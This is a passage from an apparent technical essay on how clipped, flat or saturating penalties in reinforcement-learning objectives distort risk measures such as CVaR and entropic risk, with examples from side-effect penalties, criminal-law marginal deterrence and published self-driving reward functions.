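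Clipping the loss at c fixes this, because no episode can then have a weight greater than exp(βc), and entropic risk can't exceed c. But the result then depends mostly on the designer's choice of c rather than on the policy. For the Pareto losses with β = 0.001, the same lower bound puts the result between 12,806 and 20,000 for c = 20,000, and between 88,205 and 100,000 for c = 100,000.

The worst case has the same problem with any loss that has no upper limit. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019), for example, avoids the problem by considering only bounded costs. Real losses presumably have an upper limit too, since they can't exceed the value of everything that could be lost. A bound at that level would keep entropic risk finite without reducing the penalty for any disaster, but it would usually be far higher than the bounds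 designers choose for training.

A bounded penalty can interfere with estimating CVaR. Davar and colleagues fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the losses above a threshold, so that they can use moderately bad episodes to estimate the extreme ones. Pérez Mendoza and Godin adapt this method to neural networks, using formulas that divide by the variance of the excesses over the threshold. If only catastrophes exceed the threshold and each receives the penalty K, all the excesses are equal, so there is no distribution of severity to fit. Their variance is zero, which makes the formulas undefined.

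### The three policies with a bound of 10

Clipping at 10 changes only B, so the table needs two columns for B and one each for A and C.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B, true | Policy B, bounded | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 20 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 5% quantile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| CVaR at 5% | 8 | 400 | 4 | 5 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 0.42 | about 609 | 0.21 | 5 |
| Worst case | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |

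B has by far the highest true CVaR but the lowest bounded CVaR, so a designer who minimizes CVaR at 5% would choose C using the true losses and B using the clipped ones. B's disaster is 100 times as bad as A's, but after clipping they differ only in that B's happens half as often. A designer who minimizes the worst-case loss would still choose C after clipping, although A and B now tie.

A saturating cost can give a different ranking because it also shrinks smaller losses. With a ceiling of 10 and a width of 10, the curve in the previous section gives CVaRs of 3.1 for A, 4.0 for B and 1.2 for C. This order is correct, but B looks only slightly worse than A. With the same ceiling and a width of 2, the CVaRs are 8.0, 4.0 and 9.6, so B again ranks best.

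### Is the tail measure to blame?

One could object that CVaR worked correctly and the designer gave it the wrong numbers. The table supports this objection, since the bounded mean also ranks B first, at 0.2, although the true mean ranks B last. Clipping causes the error even without tail weighting, so switching from CVaR to the mean would not fix it.

However, the mistake is bigger for the designer who uses CVaR, if we judge each choice by the measure used to make it. Given the true losses, a designer who minimizes the mean would have chosen A, with a mean loss of 0.4 instead of B's 20. A designer who minimizes CVaR would have chosen C, with a CVaR of 5 instead of B's 400. The second designer probably chose CVaR out of worry about disasters like B's, and might take B's score of 4 as evidence that it is safe.

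Tail weighting is still useful with a bounded penalty because it makes catastrophes count for more relative to ordinary costs. The bounded CVaR ranks C ahead of A, as the true CVaR does, whereas the bounded mean reverses that order. A stricter setting can also rank C ahead of B. At α = 3%, B's bounded CVaR rises to 6.7, and C comes first with 5. Raising β above about 0.78 does the same for entropic risk.

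But even these settings don't rank B as worse than A. At α = 3%, A's bounded CVaR is 10, still worse than B's 6.7. At α = 2%, both are 10. The designer can make the agent avoid catastrophes more strongly, but can't make it avoid the worse catastrophe more than the milder one.

Latha and colleagues define a risk measure as law-invariant if it depends only on the probability distribution of the outcome it scores. The mean, CVaR, entropic risk, quantiles and the worst case are all law-invariant. If two policies have the same distribution of bounded costs, every law-invariant measure gives them the same value. After bounding, a 2% chance of losing 1,000 and a 2% chance of losing a million both become a 2% chance of losing 10, so these measures score them equally for any α or β.

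## Which disaster the objective treats as worst

Clipping moved policy B ahead of policy A. The same reversal can happen with any two disasters that carry the same penalty. Suppose the lesser disaster has a true loss of D₁, the greater one D₂, and the agent receives a penalty of K for either.

1. If the disasters have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and never happen together, the mean penalty is K(p₁ + p₂). Only the sum of the probabilities matters.
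2. An agent that minimizes this penalty will therefore exchange the two disasters one for one. It gains nothing by removing a 0.1% chance of the greater disaster if that adds a 0.1% chance of the lesser one.
3. The true losses call for an exchange rate of D₂/D₁. If the greater disaster is 100 times as bad, removing a 0.1% chance of it is worth adding up to a 10% chance of the lesser one.
4. Now compare a policy that risks only the lesser disaster with one that risks only the greater. The second policy has the lower mean penalty if p₂ is smaller than p₁, and the higher mean loss if p₂D₂ is larger than p₁D₁. Both conditions hold when

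1 < p₁/p₂ < D₂/D₁

The ranking therefore reverses whenever the rarer disaster is worse by a factor greater than the ratio of the probabilities. For A and B, the losses differ by a factor of 100 and the probabilities by a factor of 2.

Suppose a delivery drone can fly over a river or a motorway. It crashes more often over the river, where gusts are stronger, but a crash there destroys only the drone. A crash on the motorway can kill people. The designer deducts 100 points for any crash.

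| | River | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| True loss in a crash | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Mean true loss | $60 | $2,000 |
| Mean penalty | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| CVaR at 5%, true | $1,200 | $40,000 |
| CVaR at 5%, penalty | 6 | 2 |

The motorway has 33 times the river's true loss but a third of its penalty. By true loss, the river is the worse choice only if the chance of a crash over it exceeds 10%, but under the penalty it is the worse choice at anything above 0.1%.

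The same inequality holds for CVaR when both probabilities are below the tail fraction α, because CVaR then divides both means by α. If either probability is above α, α replaces that probability in the inequality.

The correct exchange rate is higher for entropic risk than for the mean. With one possible disaster, entropic risk rises with p × (exp(βD) − 1), so the correct rate is the ratio of exp(βD) − 1 for the two disasters. For the disasters of A and B with β = 0.01, we calculate a rate of about 209,000, compared with 100 for the mean. The bounded penalty gives a rate of 1 under either objective.

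### Partly flat penalties

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes self-driving car rewards that penalize every collision equally, because the agent then receives the same penalty for a low-speed bump as for hitting pedestrians at high speed.

If a penalty grows too slowly with severity, the exchange rate between two disasters is the ratio of their penalties. The saturating cost with a ceiling of 10 and a width of 10 assigns a penalty of 3.93 to a loss of 10 and 10.00 to a loss of 100. Its exchange rate is 2.5 when it should be 10, so it ranks the two disasters in the wrong order whenever the smaller one is between 2.5 and 10 times as likely as the larger.

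A fixed reward for safety can have a similar effect. The emergency-braking agent in *How to Brake?* (2025) receives a penalty proportional to the relative speed of the colliding vehicles, and a constant reward if the episode ends without a collision. It loses that constant reward in any crash, however gentle. Suppose the constant is 50 and the speed penalties for two crashes are 10 and 100 (our numbers). The agent loses 60 in one crash and 150 in the other, so the exchange rate is again 2.5, even though the speed penalties have the correct ratio of 10.

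In medicine, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) distinguishes the harm rate, the share of patients who do worse under a treatment than under the alternative, from the harm value, which also counts how much worse they do. Its main method subtracts a multiple of the harm rate from the outcome, but the paper also gives results for the harm value.

Suppose two treatments have the same average outcome. The first harms 10% of patients by 1 point each, and the second harms 5% by 50 points each but helps the rest more. The penalty is based on the harm rate, so it favours the second treatment, even though that treatment's harm value is 2.5 points per patient, compared with 0.1 for the first. The outcome term includes the large harms, but other patients' gains can offset them in the average.

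### Why a tie is not harmless

A tie between two disasters might seem to do little damage, because an agent with no preference between them has no reason to seek out the worse one.

But agents usually receive other rewards, for speed, energy use or completed tasks, and any of these can break the tie. Suppose the drone has a 0.1% chance of crashing on either route, and the motorway saves a second of flying time worth 0.001 points. The agent will take the motorway, which adds $1,980 to the mean true loss per flight.

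Which disasters an agent prevents can also depend on how much reward it loses by preventing them. For example, a warehouse robot might lose 0.01 points per second and 25 points for any disaster. It can spend 2 seconds checking its grip, which removes a 0.1% chance of dropping a crate, and 3 seconds checking its battery, which removes a 0.1% chance of a fire. Each check reduces the mean disaster penalty by 0.025 points. The robot checks its grip because it loses only 0.02 points for the time, but skips the battery check because it would lose 0.03. If a fire actually does 100,000 points of damage, the battery check would have prevented 100 points of damage on average.

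The objection is right that a tie can also break in favour of the lesser disaster. Which way it breaks depends on whether more severe disasters come with more reward, as they do in many tasks. Driving faster gets a car to its destination sooner but makes a crash more violent. A heavier load earns more per trip but does more damage if it falls.

### One vase or a hundred

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) put an agent in this position in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They study penalties for side effects, meaning damage an agent does on the way to its goal. One common approach penalizes the agent for making it harder to return to a baseline state, such as its starting state.

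They define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy for getting there, where N is the number of steps the trip takes. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never arrive. The unreachability penalty is then

1 − R(current state; baseline state)

Any irreversible action brings this penalty to its maximum of 1, so the agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

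In the Box environment, a small grid of squares, the agent has to push a box aside to reach its goal. It can push the box down, which is quicker but leaves the box stuck in a corner, or take slightly longer to push it right, which leaves it movable. Neither push is strictly reversible, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. The unreachability penalty is therefore 1 either way. The agent also loses a point for every step and gains 50 for reaching the goal.

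With the unreachability penalty, the agent pushed the box into the corner, just as it did with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty multipliers, from 0.1 to 300, and three baselines, and averaged each result over 20 training runs. On a scale where the safe route scores 1 and the corner scores 0, the agent scored 0 with every baseline.

Their alternative, relative reachability, asks how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

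penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Once the box is in the corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so pushing it there now brings a larger penalty than pushing it to the right. With this penalty, the agent took the safe route almost every time. It did equally well with attainable utility, a related measure that averages the changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals.

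Relative reachability can still understate differences in severity. Suppose a room has 100 vases, each either intact or broken, and there is no discounting. When all the vases are intact, every combination of intact and broken vases is reachable. Breaking one vase rules out the half of the combinations in which it is intact, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking all 100 raises it to just under 1. By our calculation, then, breaking all 100 vases is correctly penalized more than breaking one, but less than twice as much, which is far too small a difference. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help if the weights reflected how much people value each vase.

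Another test shows that sensitivity to size can backfire. In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. When the penalty compared the current state with the starting state, relative reachability led the agent to take the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, because eating it is also irreversible. The unreachability penalty avoided this only because the moving belt put the starting state out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect the agent's choices. Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing solved the problem for relative reachability.

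The exact calculation compares every pair of states, so it does not scale much beyond these tiny environments. But the Box result clearly shows that the objective can score two kinds of damage equally, and that a small step cost can then make it favor the worse one.

### Further damage after the penalty

As with the warehouse fire, once an agent has incurred a fixed penalty, further damage adds nothing to it. In a later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues give the example of a robot that cooks an omelette. The task requires breaking eggs, which is irreversible, so the robot loses its whole reward for reversibility when it breaks the first egg, before it has done anything wrong. Setting the kitchen on fire would then add no penalty, so the robot is indifferent to further damage.

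The effect depends on what happens in the episode after the disaster. Suppose a forklift has just knocked over a rack and received a penalty of 100. It can stop, or it can drive through the debris for 20 more steps, doing further damage at every step, to make a delivery worth 3. Ignoring discounting, its returns from the moment of the accident are as follows.

| | Stop | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| The episode ends at the first damage | −100 | Not possible |
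| The episode continues, with one charge | −100 | −97 |
| The episode continues, with a charge for every damaging step | −100 | −2,097 |

The forklift scores highest by driving on if it is penalized only once. A penalty at every step gives it a strong reason to stop, but still no reason to prefer a step that dents a box to one that crushes someone's foot.

Ending the episode at the accident gives the agent no chance to do more damage afterwards, but it also gives the agent no incentive to make an unavoidable accident less severe. A car that can no longer avoid a crash receives the same penalty K whether it hits at 20 km/h or at 80. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay reduces the discounted penalty by 1%, so the car may choose a later crash over a gentler one. On a real road, the episode doesn't end at the crash. Someone may be trapped under the wheels, and the car has no training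 in what to do next.

Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, trained cars for just these last moments. In a driving simulator, they set up crashes between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds away and let the agent brake and steer. One agent lost a point for every pedestrian and car occupant in a collision. The other lost points according to the estimated risk of injury or death. For a pedestrian hit at v km/h, that risk is

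1/(1 + exp(6.9 − 0.09v))

This gives 1.5% for a pedestrian hit at 30 km/h and 18% for one hit at 60 km/h. A separate formula gives about 0.5% for a car occupant whose speed changes by 30 km/h in the crash. The first agent's penalty is 1 in all three cases. The second agent's penalty is almost 40 times as large for hitting the pedestrian at 60 km/h as for the crash involving the car occupant.

Both agents did better than a car that only brakes in a straight line, and the agent with the injury-based penalty did best. The agent with the fixed penalty probably did well because braking and steering prevent some collisions altogether, and even a fixed penalty rewards that. Porav and Newman scored all the cars with the same injury formulas that they used to train the injury-based agent. This gave that agent an advantage, but the comparison is the right one if injuries are the true loss.

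Ending episodes can also disrupt learning. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm learns to reach a target among pillars. In early trials, episodes ended at the first collision, and an agent without the extra reward for keeping its distance eventually collided in 100% of its training episodes. One possible reason is that the arm loses points at every step, so crashing early limits its losses. The final version lets the arm pass through the pillars and subtracts 0.2 from the reward for each step inside one. This gives the arm a reason to get out quickly, but the per-step penalty is the same for a light touch and a violent blow.

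### Marginal deterrence

This problem arose in criminal law long before machine learning. In his eighteenth-century treatise *Of Crimes and Punishments*, Cesare Beccaria argued that if two crimes do different amounts of harm but carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from the greater crime whenever it benefits them more.

What's missing is what economists call marginal deterrence, the extra punishment for doing something worse. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (first published in 1970), uses it to explain why societies don't impose the harshest punishment for every offense, even though a higher fine costs the state little and seems to deter more. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000, and if a minor assault and a murder both bring execution, the law gives an attacker no added reason not to kill.

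His remedy is to make the expected punishment rise with the size of the crime at least as fast as the criminal's expected gain. For the drone with a 0.1% chance of crashing on either route, a small difference in penalty is enough. If a motorway crash loses 102 points and a river crash loses 100, the motorway route's mean penalty is 0.002 higher, which outweighs the 0.001 it saves in flying time. But if the chance of a crash is 0.1% on the motorway route and 0.3% on the river route, the motorway route still scores better, because its mean penalty is 0.102 against 0.3 for the river. Marginal deterrence can therefore remove the incentive to choose a greater disaster without setting the right trade-off between risks.

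### Evidence from three-strikes laws

Economists got a chance to test the idea in 1994, when California introduced its three-strikes law. Under it, offenders with two serious or violent convictions faced at least 25 years to life for any further felony, even a minor one.

*I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (Iyengar, 2008) studied 17,264 arrest records from Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999. For offenders who faced a third strike, the median sentence rose from 1.2 to 26 years for theft and from 4 to 21 years for robbery. The sentence for robbery, which had been more than three times as long as the sentence for theft, became five years shorter.

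To separate the law's effect from other changes, Iyengar compared people who had committed the same earlier crimes in a different order. Iyengar read the law as counting two strikes for a burglary followed by a theft, but only one for the reverse order. Iyengar then compared the gap between such groups before and after the law.

Among offenders who faced a third strike, the share who committed another crime within two years fell by 14 percentage points, or 28%. Among those who did commit another crime, the probability that it was violent rose by about 9.6 points. Across the whole sample, 34% of crimes were violent. Robbery became more common and burglary less so. Murder did not increase. Iyengar attributes this to the death penalty, which kept the punishment for premeditated murder higher than for other crimes.

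The violent share of crime can rise without anyone switching to violence. If 34 of every 100 crimes are violent and the law prevents 22 of the non-violent ones, the violent share rises to 34/78, or 43.6%, which is also an increase of 9.6 points. Iyengar acknowledges this alternative explanation and attributes about three quarters of the fall in crime to fewer non-violent offenders. Some details do suggest switching, such as an increase in assaults that accompanied thefts and burglaries. Even so, Iyengar estimates that the law prevented 74,000 violent crimes a year by deterring people from crime altogether, and caused 21,000 by narrowing the gap between the penalties for violent and non-violent crime. A harsh, flat penalty can reduce severe harm overall while making it a larger share of the harm that remains.

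A more basic problem is that the study appears to misread the law. Only serious or violent felonies count as earlier strikes, whatever order they come in. The burglar who later committed an ordinary theft therefore had one strike, as did the thief who later committed a burglary. If the two groups faced the same sentences, comparing them can't reveal the effect of a third strike, and the 9.6 points deserve little weight.

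Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, compared states over time instead. They associated the laws with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run, and suggested that a few criminals killed victims and witnesses to avoid the longer sentences. The increase appeared in almost all of the 24 states with such laws. This is hard to reconcile with Iyengar's observation that states other than California rarely used theirs, because a penalty that courts hardly ever impose should have little effect on murder.

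### From offenders to trained agents

The crime statistics are thus too weak to estimate from them how much a flat penalty shifts people towards worse offences, let alone how much it would shift an agent. The reasoning behind marginal deterrence applies to agents better than the statistics do, and in some ways it fits agents more closely than it fits people.

In Iyengar's model, an offender weighs the gain from a crime against the expected punishment and a personal deterrent, such as guilt, that grows with the severity of the crime. If the punishment is the same for every crime, the formulas imply that anyone still willing to offend does better by committing the larger crime, so every remaining offender chooses violence. Real offenders did not behave this way. They differ in skill, opportunity and conscience in ways that the model leaves out. An agent that maximizes reward has no reservations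 such as guilt unless its designer or earlier training has supplied them.

Criminal law and simulators also differ in detection. Stigler points out that the state pursues serious crimes more persistently, so the expected punishment can rise with severity even when the sentence does not. In a simulator that detects every disaster, the agent receives the same penalty K each time, so the expected penalty for a disaster does not rise with its severity.

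An agent that learns by trial and error has to experience the consequences or generalize from similar ones, whereas offenders can read a law and work out what it implies before breaking it. The reversal condition describes the policy that scores best, but training may never find that policy if the greater disaster happens once in 100,000 episodes. The tie-breaking rewards are easier to learn because the drone saves a second of flying time on every trip over the motorway.

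## How much risk the size of the penalty permits

Saving a second was enough to break the tie between the drone's two routes. An agent may also accept a higher chance of disaster in return for a gain. The increase it will accept depends on the size of the penalty, even when only one kind of disaster is possible.

The indifference point is the probability of catastrophe at which a risky option and a safe one score equally under an objective. The agent takes the risk below that probability and refuses it above. We derive the indifference point for a choice between a safe option with a value of zero and a risky option with a guaranteed benefit b. The risky option also has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, which has a true loss of D and a penalty of K.

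The mean cost of the risky option is pK − b, which is below zero as long as p is below b/K.

For CVaR, the certain benefit b lowers the earlier formula for a fixed penalty to K × min(1, p/α) − b. If b is smaller than K, the agent is indifferent when p = αb/K. If b is at least K, the agent accepts any probability of catastrophe, because it does no worse than the safe option even when the catastrophe happens.

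For entropic risk, the same steps give an indifference point of (exp(βb) − 1)/(exp(βK) − 1).

Replacing K with D gives the indifference points under the true loss. The table compares the two sets of points for a benefit of 1, a penalty of 10 and a true loss of 1,000.

| Objective | Highest accepted probability, penalty of 10 | Highest accepted probability, true loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 0.1% |
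| CVaR at 5% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 9.6% | 0.00005% |
| 5% quantile | 5% | 5% |
| Worst case | 0% | 0% |

With the mean or CVaR, the agent accepts 100 times too much risk, because the true loss is 100 times the penalty. With entropic risk, it again accepts about 209,000 times too much. The bound doesn't change how much risk the agent accepts under the quantile or the worst case. The quantile allows a 5% chance of any disaster whose loss exceeds the benefit, and the worst case allows no chance of one.

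### What tail weighting makes up for

Weighting the tail with CVaR partly makes up for a penalty that is too small. With the penalty of 10, switching from the mean to CVaR lowers the accepted risk from 10% to 0.5%, which is only five times the 0.1% that the true mean allows. At α = 1%, the accepted risk would also be 0.1%, because CVaR would give a rare catastrophe 100 times the weight and the penalty is 100 times too small. CVaR can make up for a factor of at most 1/α.

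A designer who relies on this ends up with the same risk tolerance as someone who minimizes the mean true loss. But the designer who chose CVaR at 5% wanted a stricter limit of 0.005%. Reaching that limit with a penalty of 10 would require α = 0.05%, so only one episode in 2,000 would count towards the estimate. That α would also be right for only one size of disaster. If the same penalty also covers a disaster with a true loss of 100,000, the limit for that disaster should be 100 times lower still.

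### The effective size of a penalty

A collision penalty of 10 means little on its own. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* points out that its effect depends heavily on the size of the other rewards and penalties. It also depends on when the collision happens and what the agent would have done afterwards. For a penalty that ends the episode n steps from now, we can write

effective penalty = γⁿ × (K + V)

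where V is the value, at the moment of the catastrophe, of the rewards the agent would otherwise have gone on to collect. This effective penalty takes the place of K in the indifference points.

Discounting shrinks the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its full size, so a K of 10 becomes 0.066. Leaving V aside, a robot that gains 1 point now by skipping a battery check will skip it however likely a fire is 500 steps later. Even a penalty equal to the true loss of 1,000 would count as only 6.6, and a robot maximizing its mean return would accept a 15% chance of the fire.

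The duration of 500 steps depends on the simulator. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2022) reviews ten published rewards for self-driving cars. Most use a discount factor of 0.99, which halves the weight of a penalty for every 69 steps it lies ahead. Those 69 steps take 2.3 seconds in a racing game with 30 steps per second, but 2.3 minutes in a lane-changing task with two-second steps. One method, CIRL, uses a discount factor of 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, so a crash five seconds ahead counts for 0.5% of its full penalty.

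Under discounting, waiting also reduces an agent's return because it delays every later reward. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained cars to drive among copies of themselves in a simulator called Gigaflow. They kept red lights to 10 seconds or less during training, so that cars with a substantial penalty for running a red light would never gain by doing so.

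Ending the episode after a catastrophe adds the lost future rewards to the penalty. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on this effect. Its car earns up to 100 points for completing its route, in proportion to the distance it covers. A collision subtracts only 1 point but also ends the episode, so the car loses the points for the rest of the route. Ignoring discounting, the effective penalty is 101 points for a crash at the start, 51 for a crash halfway, and 2 for a crash with 1 point left to earn. The penalty is about 50 times larger at the start than near the end, even though the crash does the same harm to whoever it hits.

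*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has a similar rule. A car that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light stops where it is and becomes an obstacle for the others, so it can't reach its goal.

Running costs have the opposite effect, because they make V negative. They raise the accepted risk even when they are too low to make a crash worthwhile in itself. If K is 10 and the agent has 100 steps left at a cost of 0.05 each, the effective penalty is 5. Under the mean, the agent then accepts a 20% chance of catastrophe, instead of 10%, for a benefit of 1.

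*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose route is blocked by an obstacle. A human driver would wait, but the car may drive into the obstacle, because the accumulated penalty for waiting can exceed the penalty for a collision. The LeTS-Drive reward, one of those Knox and colleagues collected, subtracts 1 point per second and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at v metres per second. By our calculation, a car that expects to be stuck for more than 500 seconds would lose fewer points by hitting the obstacle at very low speed. It would not learn this in training, because each attempt stops after 120 seconds.

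### Kilometres per crash in published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues used indifference points to check whether published rewards ask for reasonably safe driving. They worked out the return for three trips:

- **Idle:** the car stays parked.
- **Crash:** the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination.
- **Success:** the car reaches its destination.

Almost everyone would leave a car parked rather than send it out to a certain crash. Nine of the ten rewards could be checked against this preference, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. The tenth came from a task in which collisions appeared to be impossible.

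One of the seven rewards was published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre, so a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route earns about 501 points, while a parked car earns 0. Total damage subtracts only 0.00002 points, which the car earns back by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. Another of the seven penalizes the car for driving below its desired speed. Under that reward, the parked car ends up with −3,711 points and the crashed car with 175, after a collision penalty of 50.

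In these seven cases, tail weighting can't make the agent stay parked, because both possible outcomes of driving, success and the halfway crash, score higher than not driving. Driving is therefore the better choice under CVaR, entropic risk and even a worst-case criterion, whatever the chance of a crash.

For the other two rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated the success rate q at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

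return(idle) = q × return(success) + (1 − q) × return(crash)

A car with this success rate completes q/(1 − q) trips for every crash, and the crash itself adds half a trip. This gives

kilometres per collision = (q/(1 − q) + 0.5) × length of the route

One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for getting across and subtracts 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision. Knox and colleagues put the returns at −1 for idle, −10.1 for the crash and 0.8 for success, so q is 9.1/10.9, or 83.5%. That is about five successful crossings per crash, or 0.11 km per collision on a route of about 20 metres. Part of this tolerance comes from the penalty for waiting. If the parked car lost nothing, we calculate that the accepted chance of a crash would fall from 16.5% to 7.3%.

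The LeTS-Drive reward is the strictest of the nine, at 1.02 km per collision on a 40-metre route. (The published calculation gives the return for the crash as −515.71, but this is a misprint. The formula beside it gives about −2,342, which leads to the published 1.02 km.)

Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37. All nine rewards permit a higher crash rate than that. Even LeTS-Drive's reward favours driving over parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often. Training on CVaR at 5% would cut the accepted crash rate to a twentieth, which we calculate as one collision per 21 km or so. That is still about 100 times the drunk teenager's rate.

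The comparison is rough. A 20-metre or 40-metre route through an intersection or a crowd has more hazards per kilometre than ordinary driving, and a simulator counts minor collisions that drivers never report to the police. One of the seven rewards that favoured the crash was for a racing game, where road safety standards don't apply. But even for the strictest reward, these differences would have to account for a factor of 2,000 before the crash rate it permits matched the drunk teenager's.

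Knox and colleagues suggest expressing rewards in money, which would make the accepted risk easier to judge. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that price, we calculate that a trip worth $20 justifies at most a 1-in-580,000 chance of killing someone.

### Would a realistic penalty keep the car parked?

Designers often have a reason for keeping collision penalties small. A car that is just starting to learn crashes on many of its trips. If the penalty is large, the car learns that parking scores higher than driving, and then it gets no more practice. Suppose a trip is worth 1 point and the beginner crashes half the time. Driving beats parking only if the penalty is below 2. With a penalty of 1,000, driving beats parking only if the crash rate is below 0.1%.

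In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a comparison agent trained with a sparse yes/no penalty had a collision rate of only 0.083 during training because it hardly moved. Another agent, whose reward was a weighted sum of terms for speed, collisions, lane-keeping and smooth steering, averaged 25 km/h and had 2.71 collisions per kilometre. Jaeger and colleagues keep their terminal penalty small so that, early in training, it does not discourage the car from starting to drive.

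Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or phase the penalty in. A penalty small enough that an unskilled policy keeps driving is too small for a skilled one, so it would have to grow as the car improves. They propose that designers define the true reward with the risk tolerance they want on real roads, begin training with a lower weight on collisions, and gradually raise it to its true value. In the example above, the penalty could start just under 2, approach 100 once the car crashes on 1% of trips, and reach 1,000 once it crashes on fewer than 0.1%. Because the lower weight is temporary, it doesn't change which policy is best under the true reward.

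This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues left it to later work to show that cars can learn well from rewards that pass their tests. In practice, all eight research groups that described their design process had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. A penalty chosen this way reflects what made training work, which may have little to do with the harm a crash does.

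### Driving rewards of 2025 and 2026

Some newer rewards fix part of the problem. In Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' reward, the collision penalty is larger at high speed, and the small time penalty stops while the car is stationary. Abouelazm and colleagues removed the penalty for running out of time and made the collision penalty rise with speed, from 0.5 to 1 times a weight that they tuned by experiment, so the penalty for a crash at top speed is still only twice the penalty for a light touch. Their full reward, which also penalizes driving too close to other vehicles, reduced collisions by 21% on average compared with older rewards.

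We applied the three-trip test to three recent rewards, ignoring discounting.

| Reward | Idle | Crash halfway | Success | Highest accepted chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Building reliable sim driving agents* | 0 | −0.75 | 1 | 57% |
| *CaRL* | 0 | 49 | 100 | Any |
| *What Emerges and What Breaks* | 0 | −1 | 2 | 67% |

The *CaRL* reward fails the test, because the car earns 50 points by the halfway mark and loses only 1 for the crash.

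*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. In the table, a crash ends the trip, but in the simulator the car can drive on after a collision. A car that crashes once and still arrives therefore scores 0.25, more than it would by staying parked.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, train cars on a map of Tartu in Estonia. A car earns 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints and loses C × (1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second. The weight C varies at random between 0 and 1 during training, so that the traffic includes both careful and reckless drivers. The table uses the most careful setting, C = 1, with a crash at 10 metres per second, and leaves out small terms such as lane-keeping. The crash loses the car 2 points, so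 a car that crashes halfway scores less than a parked one. But driving still scores higher on average than parking, even if the car crashes halfway on almost two trips in three. At that speed the eight waypoints cover about 400 metres, so driving breaks even with parking at 0.4 km per collision, a less strict limit than LeTS-Drive's.

Recent papers suggest that the older habits persist. *REAP* (2026), on automated parking, describes a fixed negative reward for any collision as typical of standard methods. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for refining driving models after initial training, finds that designers usually set the weights of different rewards by hand. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) warns that combining safety, comfort and efficiency into a single number often biases what the car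 learns.

Newer rewards have thus improved in some respects, but they still permit very high risk. Cars trained on them may crash much less often than that risk implies, because the indifference point is the most risk an agent would accept rather than stay parked, and a safer way of driving that earns the same other rewards always scores better. The cars of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. After 1.6 billion kilometres of practice, they could probably avoid most crashes while giving up little of their other rewards, so even a modest penalty was enough.

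Results like this may not hold in other traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that cars trained among copies of themselves had low collision rates when driving among those copies, but not when driving among cars that followed a standard driver model.

The size of the penalty matters most when the car has to give something up to be safe. We calculate that under Sisask and colleagues' most careful setting, a car with one waypoint left would accept up to an 11% chance of crashing at 10 metres per second rather than miss the waypoint.

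## Why a cost that levels off makes an agent gamble in bad situations

The car with one waypoint left risks a crash for a reward it would otherwise miss. A cost that levels off can also lead an agent to take risks that make the outcome worse on average, because once things are bad enough, making them worse adds almost nothing to the cost.

Suppose a designer clips losses at 10 and an agent is about to lose 20. It can accept the loss, which is clipped to 10, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of losing nothing and a 99% chance of losing 10,000. The gamble has a mean clipped loss of 9.9, so an agent that minimizes mean clipped loss takes it, even though the mean true loss rises from 20 to 9,900.

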